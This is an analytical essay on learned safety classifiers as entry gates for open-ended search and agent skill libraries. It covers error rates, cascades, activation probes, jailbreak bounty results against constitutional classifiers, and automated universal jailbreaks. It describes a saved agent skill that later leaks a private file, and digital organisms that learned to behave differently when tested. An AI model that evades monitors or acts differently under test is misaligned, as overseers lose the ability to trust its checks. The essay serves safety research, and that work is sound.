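# Learned safety classifiers as the entry test for open-ended search

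## How a safety classifier decides what an open-ended search may keep

An open-ended search is a computer program that keeps producing new things without working towards one fixed goal. These things, called artifacts, may be texts, images, programs or instructions that an AI agent saves for its own later use. The program stores some artifacts in an archive and alters them to make new ones. It can make far more artifacts than people can review, so some designers use a safety classifier (a machine-learning model that sorts harmful content from harmless) to help decide which ones to keep.

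Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, built a system of this kind at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Its agent solves tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. After each round, the system turns the record of the agent's work into short written lessons, or skills. A new skill starts in a holding area that the agent cannot see. To leave it, the skill must have the right format and must not lower the agent's success rate on a set of held-out tasks. A language model then reads the skill once, checking for invented facts, contradictions with skills already in the library, and recommendations of unsafe operations. From the skills that pass, the system selects those that work well together and adds them to the agent's instructions, where they guide its work and serve as reference material when the system writes the next round of skills.

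Shang and colleagues worry mostly about skills that make the agent worse at its job. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with more serious harm. A user asks a coding agent to write a Git hook (a script that runs automatically at set points in a programmer's work) that sends local configuration files to a team address, and to save this as the standard convention. Many tasks later, in a new session, someone asks only for the usual hooks on a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and posts a private file to an outside address, though the same request is safe without the skill.

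Deployed agents already keep libraries of this sort. Nous Research's *Skills System*, the documentation for its Hermes agent, describes a folder that holds both skills the agent wrote and skills the user installed, and the agent can modify or delete any of them. Admission checks, where they exist, need not use a learned classifier. *FlowEvo* (2026), another system that saves skills, tests safety against lists of banned imports and calls. Such lists are predictable, but they cover only what someone thought to include. A learned classifier can respond to harms that nobody listed, but it also makes mistakes that are hard to anticipate. The gate is the classifier together with its acceptance threshold, and a proposal is any new artifact offered to the archive.

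### What makes a search open-ended

"Open-ended" had a loose meaning for a long time. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave it an exact one: a system is open-ended, for a given observer, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer has a statistical model that predicts future artifacts from past ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the model's error on artifact T when it has seen the artifacts up to time t, and E for the average over chance. Then:

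- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnable: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer's model were frozen today, there would always be a later artifact that it predicts worse. Any given artifact becomes easier to predict as the model keeps learning.

A television showing random static is learnable at first, but it fails the novelty condition because nothing new appears once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. Switching the television to arbitrary new channels produces novelty each time, but it fails the learnability condition because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Whether a system meets both conditions also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but learn nothing from them,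 a student of aerospace engineering would find them novel and learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject would understand everything and find nothing new.

A classifier that its developers train once and then leave alone looks a lot like the frozen observer in the novelty condition. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the same definition in *Position* and conclude that safety in an open-ended system depends on time, and that a certificate issued on today's artifacts may fail for later ones. But predicting an artifact and classifying it are different tasks. A spam filter can correctly classify an email that no one could have predicted. To show that novelty will make the classifier fail, one also needs the premise that harmful artifacts become harder to *recognise* as they become harder to predict. That premise may well be true, but it does not follow from novelty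 and learnability.

The definition also allows for systems that are open-ended only for a time. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, whose novelty began to level off after about a month. A search that stays inventive indefinitely is still partly hypothetical.

### The MAP-Elites loop, and where the gate goes

To see what a gate does to a search, it helps to have a definite search in hand. The usual one is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in a few lines of pseudocode. The user picks a measure of performance and a few features of interest, then cuts each feature into ranges, which gives a grid of cells. If the artifacts are robot designs, the performance might be speed and the features height and weight, and the program then looks for the fastest tall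 heavy robot, the fastest tall light robot, and so on through the grid. It starts from a batch of random designs and then repeats five steps:

1. It chooses an occupied cell at random and takes the artifact there as the parent.
2. It alters a copy of the parent, by random changes or by mixing in parts of another stored artifact.
3. It describes the result by measuring its features, and these determine which cell the result belongs to.
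4. It tests the result, which gives a performance score.
5. It stores the result if that cell is empty or if the score beats the occupant's. In the second case it discards the occupant.

MAP-Elites compares candidates only within the same cell, so a short robot never competes with a tall one. This makes it a divergent search, one that rewards being different from what it has already found. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses the same loop to evolve questions on which a language model then trains, and its archive is a growing set of hard but solvable problems.

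(A fixed grid has finitely many cells, so plain MAP-Elites is arguably not open-ended at all. Norstein, Ellefsen and Glette (2023), in *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites*, got round this by making novelty itself one of the grid's dimensions, so that the map could go on developing.)

The obvious place for the gate is step 5, where a proposal would be kept only if its cell is empty or beatable and the gate accepts it. The gate could also go between steps 2 and 3, before the proposal is tested. The difference is serious for programs and robot controllers, because testing them means running them, and a gate at step 5 comes too late to prevent whatever happens during the test. It matters less for a text, which may only need to be scored. In the Tencent system, the agent tries out each skill before the language model reads it, which is tolerable because the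 trials take place in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

A designer must also decide how much of the classifier's output to give the search. With verdict feedback, the search receives only whether the classifier accepted a proposal. With score feedback, it receives the classifier's score and can favor parents with better scores.

### An older device: the minimal criterion

Pass/fail conditions for reproduction are older than safety classifiers. In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions that an evolutionary process must satisfy to be open-ended, which Hughes and colleagues restate. Two of them are that individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and that evolution should keep creating new opportunities to meet it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists minimal criteria with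 two other mechanisms that keep an open-ended search spreading outwards: niching, in which organisms escape competition by living differently, and coevolution, in which organisms and their surroundings change each other.

Formally, a gate is a minimal criterion. In an artificial-life simulation, such a criterion is typically an event in the simulated world, such as a creature reaching a spot where it can copy itself, and any creature that gets there has met the criterion. A gate instead tests whether the classifier's score for a proposal falls on the right side of a threshold, so a harmful proposal can still pass.

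In ordinary open-ended evolution, new ways of meeting the criterion are desirable. With a learned safety classifier as the criterion, the demand for new opportunities is awkward because a new way of passing might be a new kind of harmless artifact or a new kind of classification error, and steps 1 to 5 treat the two alike.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Mao and colleagues have a language model rate the content of each saved skill from 1 (safe) to 5, and they count a skill as unsafe at 3 or above. Lowering the threshold to 2 would flag more of the unsafe skills but also more of the harmless ones, and raising it to 4 would do the reverse. Either change would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

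The miss rate, m, is the share of harmful proposals that the gate accepts. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of harmless proposals that it rejects. The table shows how many of a million proposals fall into each of the four possible outcomes if 1 in 1,000 is harmful, m is 5%, and f is 1%.

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposal (1,000) | Miss: 50 | Correct rejection: 950 |
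| Harmless proposal (999,000) | Correct acceptance: 989,010 | False rejection: 9,990 |

A miss that the archive goes on to store is a leak. What an operator mostly wants to know is how much of the accepted material is harmful, and the left-hand column gives the answer. Let h be the harmful share of proposals. A fraction hm of all proposals is harmful and accepted, and a fraction (1 − h)(1 − f) is harmless and accepted. So:

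harmful share of what the gate accepts = hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − f))

With the numbers above, the harmful share of kept proposals is 0.00005 / (0.00005 + 0.98901), or about 5 in 100,000. But more than nine in ten of the rejected proposals (right-hand column) are harmless.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. The gate multiplies the odds that an artifact is harmful by m / (1 − f), which here is about one-twentieth. False rejections barely affect this factor, so a gate that rejects more safe artifacts reduces the search's variety without making the archive much cleaner, unless it also lowers m. The harmful share therefore depends mainly on h and m. If the search starts proposing harmful artifacts one time in ten, and the gate starts missing half of them, that share rises from 5 in 100,000 to about 5 in 100.

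The value of m can rise without any change to the classifier. It is an average over the harmful proposals the search makes, so it goes up if they shift towards a kind the classifier handles badly. A developer who measures m on a collection of harmful texts has measured it only for those texts.

People also disagree somewhat about what counts as a miss. When Mao and colleagues had three people label records of agents at work, pairs of annotators agreed on about 94% of them. With labels like these, a miss rate of 5% is about as large as the disagreement between annotators.

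No gate can eliminate both kinds of error in general. A gate that rejects everything has m = 0 but is useless. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study gates that decide whether to accept a proposed update to an agent. They prove that, if the agents and updates can be arbitrary programs, no procedure that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject every non-improvement. This holds even if the gate can use randomness, with bounded error. The theorem concerns improvement rather than harm, and its proof uses programs that refer to the gate itself, so it doesn't give error rates for a classifier of, say, short texts.

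One can at least measure this sort of contamination. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a filter that automatically labels some recorded agent runs as failures, so that an evaluation model can learn from them. At most 10% of these labels may be wrong, and across six rounds the true error rate ranged from zero to 4.1%. The guarantee depends on a separate set of human-labeled tasks that receive no automatic labels. The method is encouraging, but the scale is less so, because a 10% limit is about 2,000 times the harmful share in the worked example. At that share, 5 in 100,000, a person inspecting accepted artifacts at random would have to check about 20,000 on average to find a single leak.

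### Why an archive differs from a stream of answers

Companies already put classifiers on the outputs of chatbots, and it is tempting to think of a gate on an archive as the same thing. On a stream of separate answers, a miss lets through one harmful answer and the next request starts afresh. Shang and colleagues write the growth of their skill library in a way that makes the contrast plain:

M(r) = M(r − 1) ∪ G(S(r)), with S(r) drawn from π(· | M(r − 1))

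Here M(r) is the library after round r, S(r) is the batch of new skills, G is the gate, and π is the process that writes new skills given the old library. The old library appears twice because it carries over into the new one and also shapes the next batch the gate checks. So h and m in round r depend partly on what the gate admitted earlier, unlike in a filter whose outputs do not feed back into its inputs.

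MAP-Elites keeps an artifact until a better one turns up for the same cell. A leak that performs well can therefore stay in the archive for a very long time, and the program may pick it as a parent on each turn of the loop. Its descendants may also end up in distant cells. Mouret and Clune suggest that altering an artifact from a distant cell can be a better way to fill a cell than searching for that cell alone.

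The classifier's verdict also persists. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security layer for agents in which a language model judges each skill safe or unsafe before its first use. Skills judged safe go on a list and are not inspected again unless their content changes. This saves money and is sensible if the first verdict was right, but a wrong verdict stands until somebody edits the skill. The practice seems to be common. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that almost no system validates a stored procedure again before reusing it.

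The classifier also screens every descendant of a leak, so it has many more chances to catch the problem, but these chances are not independent. A lightly altered copy shares most of its features with its parent, and if those features led to a low harm score once, they will often do so again. The Tencent reviewer adds another dependence because it checks new skills for contradictions with skills already in the library. A leaked skill therefore becomes part of the standard for judging later proposals.

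Unlike a stream, an archive lets the operator apply new tests to stored artifacts later. If the system also records each artifact's lineage, meaning which stored artifacts it descends from, the operator can trace the descendants of an unsafe artifact that the classifier wrongly admitted. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, lists eight safeguards as necessary for deployment, including an admission-time scanner and a log of every addition, merger and deletion.

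### Where the question was first posed

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked whether and how anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. They thought the main difficulty was that the designer controls those products only indirectly. The designer of an open-ended search sets up incentives and surroundings and then waits to see what they produce, whereas the designer of an ordinary optimiser more or less specifies the product. They compared the role to regulating an economy. They acknowledged that they offered few firm recommendations.

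Ecoffet and colleagues proposed an experiment on selective discovery, which means finding the good regions of a search space without ever evaluating anything catastrophic. It would reuse a 2015 MAP-Elites experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, in which each cell stood for one category of an image classifier and a picture's performance was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to that category. The experimenter would give the search a list of desirable cells and a list of undesirable ones. The search would have to reach high scores in all the desirable cells without ever finding a high-scoring picture for an undesirable one. It could control only the choice of parents, and Ecoffet and colleagues thought it might exploit semantic relationships between the categories. In a simpler version, a search for novel robot behaviours would collect as many as it could without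 ever evaluating one that drives into a wall.

The benchmark is stricter than a real gate in one way and easier in another. It is stricter because a single miss at any point fails the run. At the rates in the table above, about one in every 20,000 proposals is harmful and gets past the gate, so a long run would almost certainly fail. The benchmark is easier because it treats the image classifier's score as the truth. The error that matters for a safety gate is a wrongly low score for a forbidden category, and the benchmark would not count that as a failure.

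Nobody appears to have run either version. *Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) comes closest, with a planning method for controlling machines. Its Safe MAP-Elites planner breeds only from controllers with zero safety cost. Controllers with a positive cost may stay in the collection but leave no offspring, and if there are too few safe parents, the program adds random controllers to make up the number. This is almost exactly a minimal criterion for safety. In tests on two simulated pendulums, the paper's planners helped the learning agent avoid unsafe states while it explored. But the engineers defined "unsafe" by an exact rule (in one task, an angle between 20 and 30 degrees). The program learned a model of how the pendulum moves, so the experiment tests errors in predicting that movement but doesn't test errors in recognising harm.

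Work on open-ended systems has meanwhile continued without settling the question. *OMNI* (2023), which uses models of what people find interesting to choose tasks for an agent, suggested that feedback from an AI model might reduce the chance of selecting dangerous tasks, but left open how well this would work. *Habitats* (2026), a framework that automatically generates goals for agents, kept its experiments inside sandboxed simulations. For real-world use, it calls for restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval and a reliable way to halt and roll back, which suggests that a classifier alone is not known to be enough.

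Without the direct experiment, there are three positions to choose between. The first is that a well-built classifier can keep the archive acceptably clean however long the search runs, because its miss rate can be low enough and stay low enough. The second is that the search will come to favour harmful artifacts that the classifier misses, because it breeds from whatever passes. The third, which draws on the argument of Sheth and colleagues about certificates that lapse, is that a classifier can work only if its developers retrain it as the archive grows.

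## The case that a well-built classifier can hold

The best evidence for the first position comes from chatbots. Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it has paid people to try to get past them. These people want a harmful answer, and they adapt each attempt to the result of the last one. An open-ended search usually has no such aim. If they seldom succeed, it seems reasonable to expect that a search for novelty alone will succeed even less often.

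The chatbot results may not carry over to archives, and they are less clear than their headline figures suggest. But nobody appears to have tested an archive's entry classifier nearly as rigorously as the chatbot classifiers.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a constitution, a list of rules naming the kinds of content a classifier should block or allow. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules class purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software rewrites these examples in other languages, other wordings and the styles of known attacks, so that the classifier learns from the same content in many forms. The developers then train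 a language model as the classifier, using the labelled examples and a large pool of harmless requests.

When Sharma and colleagues left out the harmless rules, the classifier became worse at stopping attacks, presumably because it could no longer locate the boundary between harmful and harmless content and needed a looser threshold to avoid rejecting everything near it.

To choose the thresholds, they first set limits on false rejections. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. They then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that missed the fewest attacks within those limits.

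Larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false rejection rate, as did classifiers with more training data or more kinds of rewriting. This is encouraging for the view that a classifier can hold against attacks, because developers can generally lower the miss rate by increasing any of the three.

### What happened in the first tests

Anthropic first tested a prototype by red teaming, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a guarded model to give detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part. They gave the participants ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000. They estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

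None of the 113 reports contained a strategy that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. At full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all of their reports combined.

This result is impressive, but the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. That puts it partway to a gate that rejects everything.

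A later version, built for chemical weapons only, was much more practical. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of some 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanied the paper, also reports a week-long public test on chemical-weapons questions, in which 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts over roughly 3,700 combined hours. The system held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

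Anthropic notes that this test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants quickly learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week, as it could have in normal operation. Both points are fair for a chatbot, but they don't help the first position much, because an entry test that developers train only once doesn't change either, and the archive shows the search whether each proposal passed.

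### Reading the request and the answer together

The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Many answers are hard to judge without seeing the request. "Heat it gently for an hour" may be cooking advice or something much more harmful, depending on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement for the pair, an exchange classifier that reads the request and then checks the answer in that context as the model writes it. It didn't need a new training method, since the existing request classifier did the new job well. It used about 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read the answers too.

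A smaller classifier, about a third the size of the main one, screens every exchange first to bring the cost down. It cannot refuse anything itself, but it passes suspicious exchanges, around a tenth of the traffic, to the main classifier, which decides whether to refuse them. The small classifier can therefore flag harmless requests quite often without inconveniencing users.

Such an arrangement, called a cascade, saves money but does not by itself catch more. Suppose the first stage fails to escalate a share *a* of harmful items, and the second stage accepts a share *b* of the harmful items that reach it. Then:

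miss rate of the cascade = a + (1 − a)b

With a = 1% and b = 5%, the result is just under 6%, slightly worse than the second stage alone on those items. Safety improves indirectly, because a developer who runs the expensive classifier on a tenth of the traffic can afford a better one.

### Probes on the model's own activations

In the final version, the first stage is hardly a separate classifier at all. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the token (a word or part of a word) at position t, with activations a(t), the probe's score is

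z(t) = w · a(t) + b

where w holds the weights and b is a constant. A high score means that the exchange looks harmful. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe is almost free. Cunningham and colleagues work out the arithmetic for one openly available model, where a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Training the probe is harder than this makes it sound. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm all through the shared paragraph, though the paragraph is innocent in both. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by averaging the score over 16 tokens and then weighting each position's contribution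 to the training error by

exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(s))

where z̄ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. Positions where the probe is confident of harm dominate the training, and innocent openings count for very little. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts for a lot, which is right for a system in which a single alarm ends the answer.

With both changes and activations from every layer, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe beat the smaller of the two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

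### Why it helps if classifiers make different mistakes

When the probe escalates an exchange in the production system, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and a separate classifier's score (45%). How much the separate classifier helps depends on whether it misses the same things as the probe.

A simpler rule makes the point easier to see. Suppose each of two classifiers misses 5% of harmful artifacts, and the gate rejects whatever either of them rejects. An artifact now gets through only if both miss it. If r is the correlation between their misses, and m is the miss rate of each, then:

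share that both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)

If the misses are unrelated (r = 0), only 0.25% of harmful artifacts get through. The share rises to 2.6% at r = 0.5 and to the original 5% at r = 1, where the second classifier adds no protection. Averaging the two scores has a similar benefit, because errors that the classifiers do not share tend to cancel. It also avoids simply adding up their false rejections.

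Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on red-teaming exchanges agreed less closely with those of the larger separate classifier than the scores of the two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped far more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two separate classifiers brought only a modest gain. (They chose the best weighting for each pair on the same exchanges they used to score it, which flatters the results a little. Equal weights did almost as well for the pairing with the probe, so it probably doesn't matter much.)

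This doesn't fix a harm that nobody wrote into the constitution. The probe and the separate classifiers may process the evidence differently, but they were trained to detect the same harms, because their examples came from the same rules. An open-ended search is supposed to produce kinds of artifact that its designers did not foresee, and for a new kind of harm r could be close to 1.

### Counting the vulnerabilities

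Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with paid red teamers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The table gives the counts, the rates, and the share of ordinary traffic each system refused.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Ordinary traffic refused |
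|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The rates fall by almost three quarters from top to bottom, but the intervals give much weaker evidence of a decline. The intervals are based on a Poisson model of each count, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at a steady rate. The production system had one event in about 1,736 hours of effort, so its upper limit is the expected count λ at which one or fewer events would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ of about 5.6, or 0.028 per thousand attempts. The lower limit, found the same way, is about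 0.0001 per thousand.

The interval for the newest system contains the oldest system's rate. If the production system were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts should have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of improvement.

Pooling the three systems that read the request and answer together gives a better comparison. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 0.008 per thousand, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.016. If the underlying rate had not changed since the oldest system, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4 or 5 times in 100. The exchange design therefore seems likely to have roughly halved the rate. The data provide almost no evidence on whether the production system is harder to break than the two before it.

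Even these intervals are probably too narrow, since attempts are not independent. A red teamer may spend 30 hours building one strategy, as the person who broke the production system did. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with marking guides. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the comparison may slightly favor the older systems.

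The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper's sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The production system also refuses slightly more than the two systems just before it.

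The evidence for the savings is much stronger. The production system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the plain exchange classifier, and there is no sign that it is easier to break. It refuses about 1 in 2,000 ordinary requests, while the prototype refused 44%. This improvement removes an old objection to the first position, that a gate strict enough to be safe would have to reject a large share of everything submitted to it.

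A classifier can have universal jailbreaks even when bounty participants find none. The paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some using automated tools and substantial effort.

Sharma and colleagues had acknowledged similar limits. Their participants were only a sample of the people who might attack such a system. Payments began once an attack drew out half the detail an unguarded model would give, so participants had less reason to look for stronger attacks. The automatic marking had trouble separating dangerous instructions from general knowledge. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a while after the classifier had flagged it. They expected further testing to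 reveal more weaknesses and recommended using other defences alongside the classifiers.

### Later results from governments and from Anthropic

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to break the safeguards of many companies' models. It found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

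Davies also found that general ability explains only about 10% of the variation between models in resistance to attack, and he credits the improvement to engineering effort. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that more data and larger classifiers help. These findings support the claim that developers can make an entry test much better than it is now. Seven hours may not be long for an automated search, however, since a program can run for months.

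The 2026 results are stronger evidence against the view that a well-built classifier can hold, because the attacks were automated. In February AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In October Anthropic compared its own automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run from April to September on its biological-weapons classifiers. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

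This comparison does not measure how many of the attacks would have helped someone build a weapon. It also gives no failure rate for the classifiers, because it was a contest between attackers. But it does affect how to read the table above, whose rates describe what people found, mostly by their own efforts. Some of them were presumably using scripts, since they made about 114 attempts an hour on the production system. A low rate of discovery by people is weaker evidence about a fully automated search.

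When Anthropic published the system card for its model Fable 5.1 in 2026, it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It had set the model's classifiers to be cautious because the model is skilled at computer security, and it accepted that they would block some harmless work.

### From a chatbot to an archive

An archive is in several respects easier to guard than a chatbot. A chatbot's user is waiting for an answer, so the classifier has to judge the answer while the model is still writing it. An archive's gate can run on the finished artifact, and it can take an hour and use five classifiers. A false rejection doesn't offend a user either, though it may hurt the search. The designer also controls what information the search receives. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access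 to the classifier scores, which helped them find vulnerabilities faster. A designer therefore has good reason to tell the search only whether an artifact was accepted or rejected, and to withhold the scores.

The exchange classifier is harder to transfer. The nearest equivalent would read each proposal together with its parents and the instruction that produced it, which may well help. But the request that reveals the harm, which a chatbot receives before it answers, may come long after a skill is saved. The coding agent that saved the unsafe Git hook did harm only after an ordinary request in a later session, and no gate could have read that request when the hook was saved.

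A smaller difficulty is that probes need a language model's activations, and a MAP-Elites search that alters robot designs at random has none. The operator could give each artifact to a language model and probe the model's activations as it reads. That should work for texts and programs, since probes learn from finished exchanges anyway, but it's less obvious that it would work for other kinds of artifact.

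A bigger problem is that every figure in the table concerns only a few kinds of weapon. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* says that the classifiers focus on specific harms, which is sensible for a chatbot because those harms are the gravest. Protection can be weak outside the well-defended areas. Davies puts the time needed to get help with biological misuse at about 5 hours, and the time for other harmful content at about 10 minutes. An operator who worries only about nerve agents could perhaps rely on the 5-hour figure, but one who has to keep every sort of harmful program or skill out of an archive could not.

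A classifier also screens only what passes through it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's own biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Similarly, where users can add their own skills to an archive, as with the Hermes agent, a classifier applied only to the search will not check those skills.

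The tests counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which are strategies that work on at least six of eight questions, whereas a leak is one harmful artifact. Many attacks that fall short of a high-risk vulnerability would still produce a leak. Sharma and colleagues checked a random tenth of the attempts from their bounty programme against several versions of the system. Claude with only its ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them, and with both classifiers in place the figure was 0.5%. That is 5 per thousand attempts, several hundred times the rates in the table, and it comes from the very strict prototype. An operator who took 0.005 per thousand as the rate at which harmful artifacts get through would greatly underestimate it.

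The same figures imply that about 1 in 28 of the attempts that would have worked without classifiers still worked with them, a miss rate of roughly 4%. For the machine-written attacks on the more practical version, the miss rate is about 1 in 20, or 5%. These rates are much less reassuring than the single break in 198,000 attempts by people.

A defender of the first position can fairly reply that those miss rates are for content somebody deliberately tried to get past a classifier. Most harmful artifacts that an open-ended search produces by accident will not have been disguised, and a classifier should catch plain examples far more often than disguised ones. If so, the true miss rate for an archive could start well below 4%. It could rise later if accidental harms become harder to recognize after the search has bred for a long time from whatever the classifier let through.

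## The case that selection finds what the classifier gets wrong

On the second position, the miss rate will rise in just this way, and nobody has to attack the classifier for it to happen. The argument has four steps:

1. A classifier learns what harm looks like from examples. It is mostly right about artifacts that resemble them, but its verdicts on unfamiliar artifacts may have little to do with harm.
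2. A divergent search keeps producing unfamiliar artifacts.
3. The archive stores whatever passes, including artifacts that pass only because the classifier is wrong about them.
4. Offspring resemble their parents, so wrong verdicts tend to recur within a lineage.

If all this is right, the harmful artifacts that survive will increasingly be ones the classifier can't recognize.

A small calculation shows how fast selection could raise the gate's miss rate. Suppose a search makes 10,000 harmful proposals. Of these, 9,900 are of a familiar kind, which the gate misses 1% of the time, and 100 are of an odd kind, which it misses 90% of the time. The gate accepts 99 familiar ones and 90 odd ones, a miss rate of 1.9%. But odd artifacts now make up 48% of the harmful ones in the archive. If these 189 become the parents of the next harmful proposals, and offspring are always the same kind as their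 parents, the miss rate rises to 43% in the next round and 89% in the round after that.

A real rise would be slower, because offspring don't always resemble their parents and harmless parents will keep producing harmful offspring of the familiar kind. More importantly, the calculation covers only the mix of harmful artifacts, not how common they are. A gate with a false rejection rate of 1% accepts 99% of harmless proposals and 90% of the unusual harmful ones, so harmless lineages still have a slight advantage. Harm will spread at their expense only if something besides the gate favors it.

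### When the forbidden trait is useful

The clearest example comes from research that Wilke and colleagues published in 2001, and it involves no learned classifier. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that evolve by copying themselves with occasional errors, cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, since this would have made his results harder to interpret. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories from researchers in the field, describes what he did. After every mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the rest.

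Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually traced the rise to the test environment, which always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly once back in the population.

He changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the ordinary environment. This helped, but the rates went on rising. An organism could run faster by performing certain tasks, and the organisms now performed those tasks only some of the time. Suppose that one performs such a task with probability p. It gets through a single test with probability 1 − p and then has the benefit of the task a fraction p of the time, so its gain is roughly proportional to

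p(1 − p)

which is greatest at p = 1/2, where half of such organisms survive the test. With k independent tests the gain becomes p(1 − p)^k, which is greatest at p = 1/(k + 1). Nine tests would push p down to one in ten and cut the greatest possible gain from 0.25 to about 0.04. Repeated testing therefore weakens the incentive a good deal but does not remove it.

Ofria's final remedy worked. The system tracked copying rates along each lineage and, in real time, deleted any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. It now monitored organisms during the run and no longer relied on an entry test.

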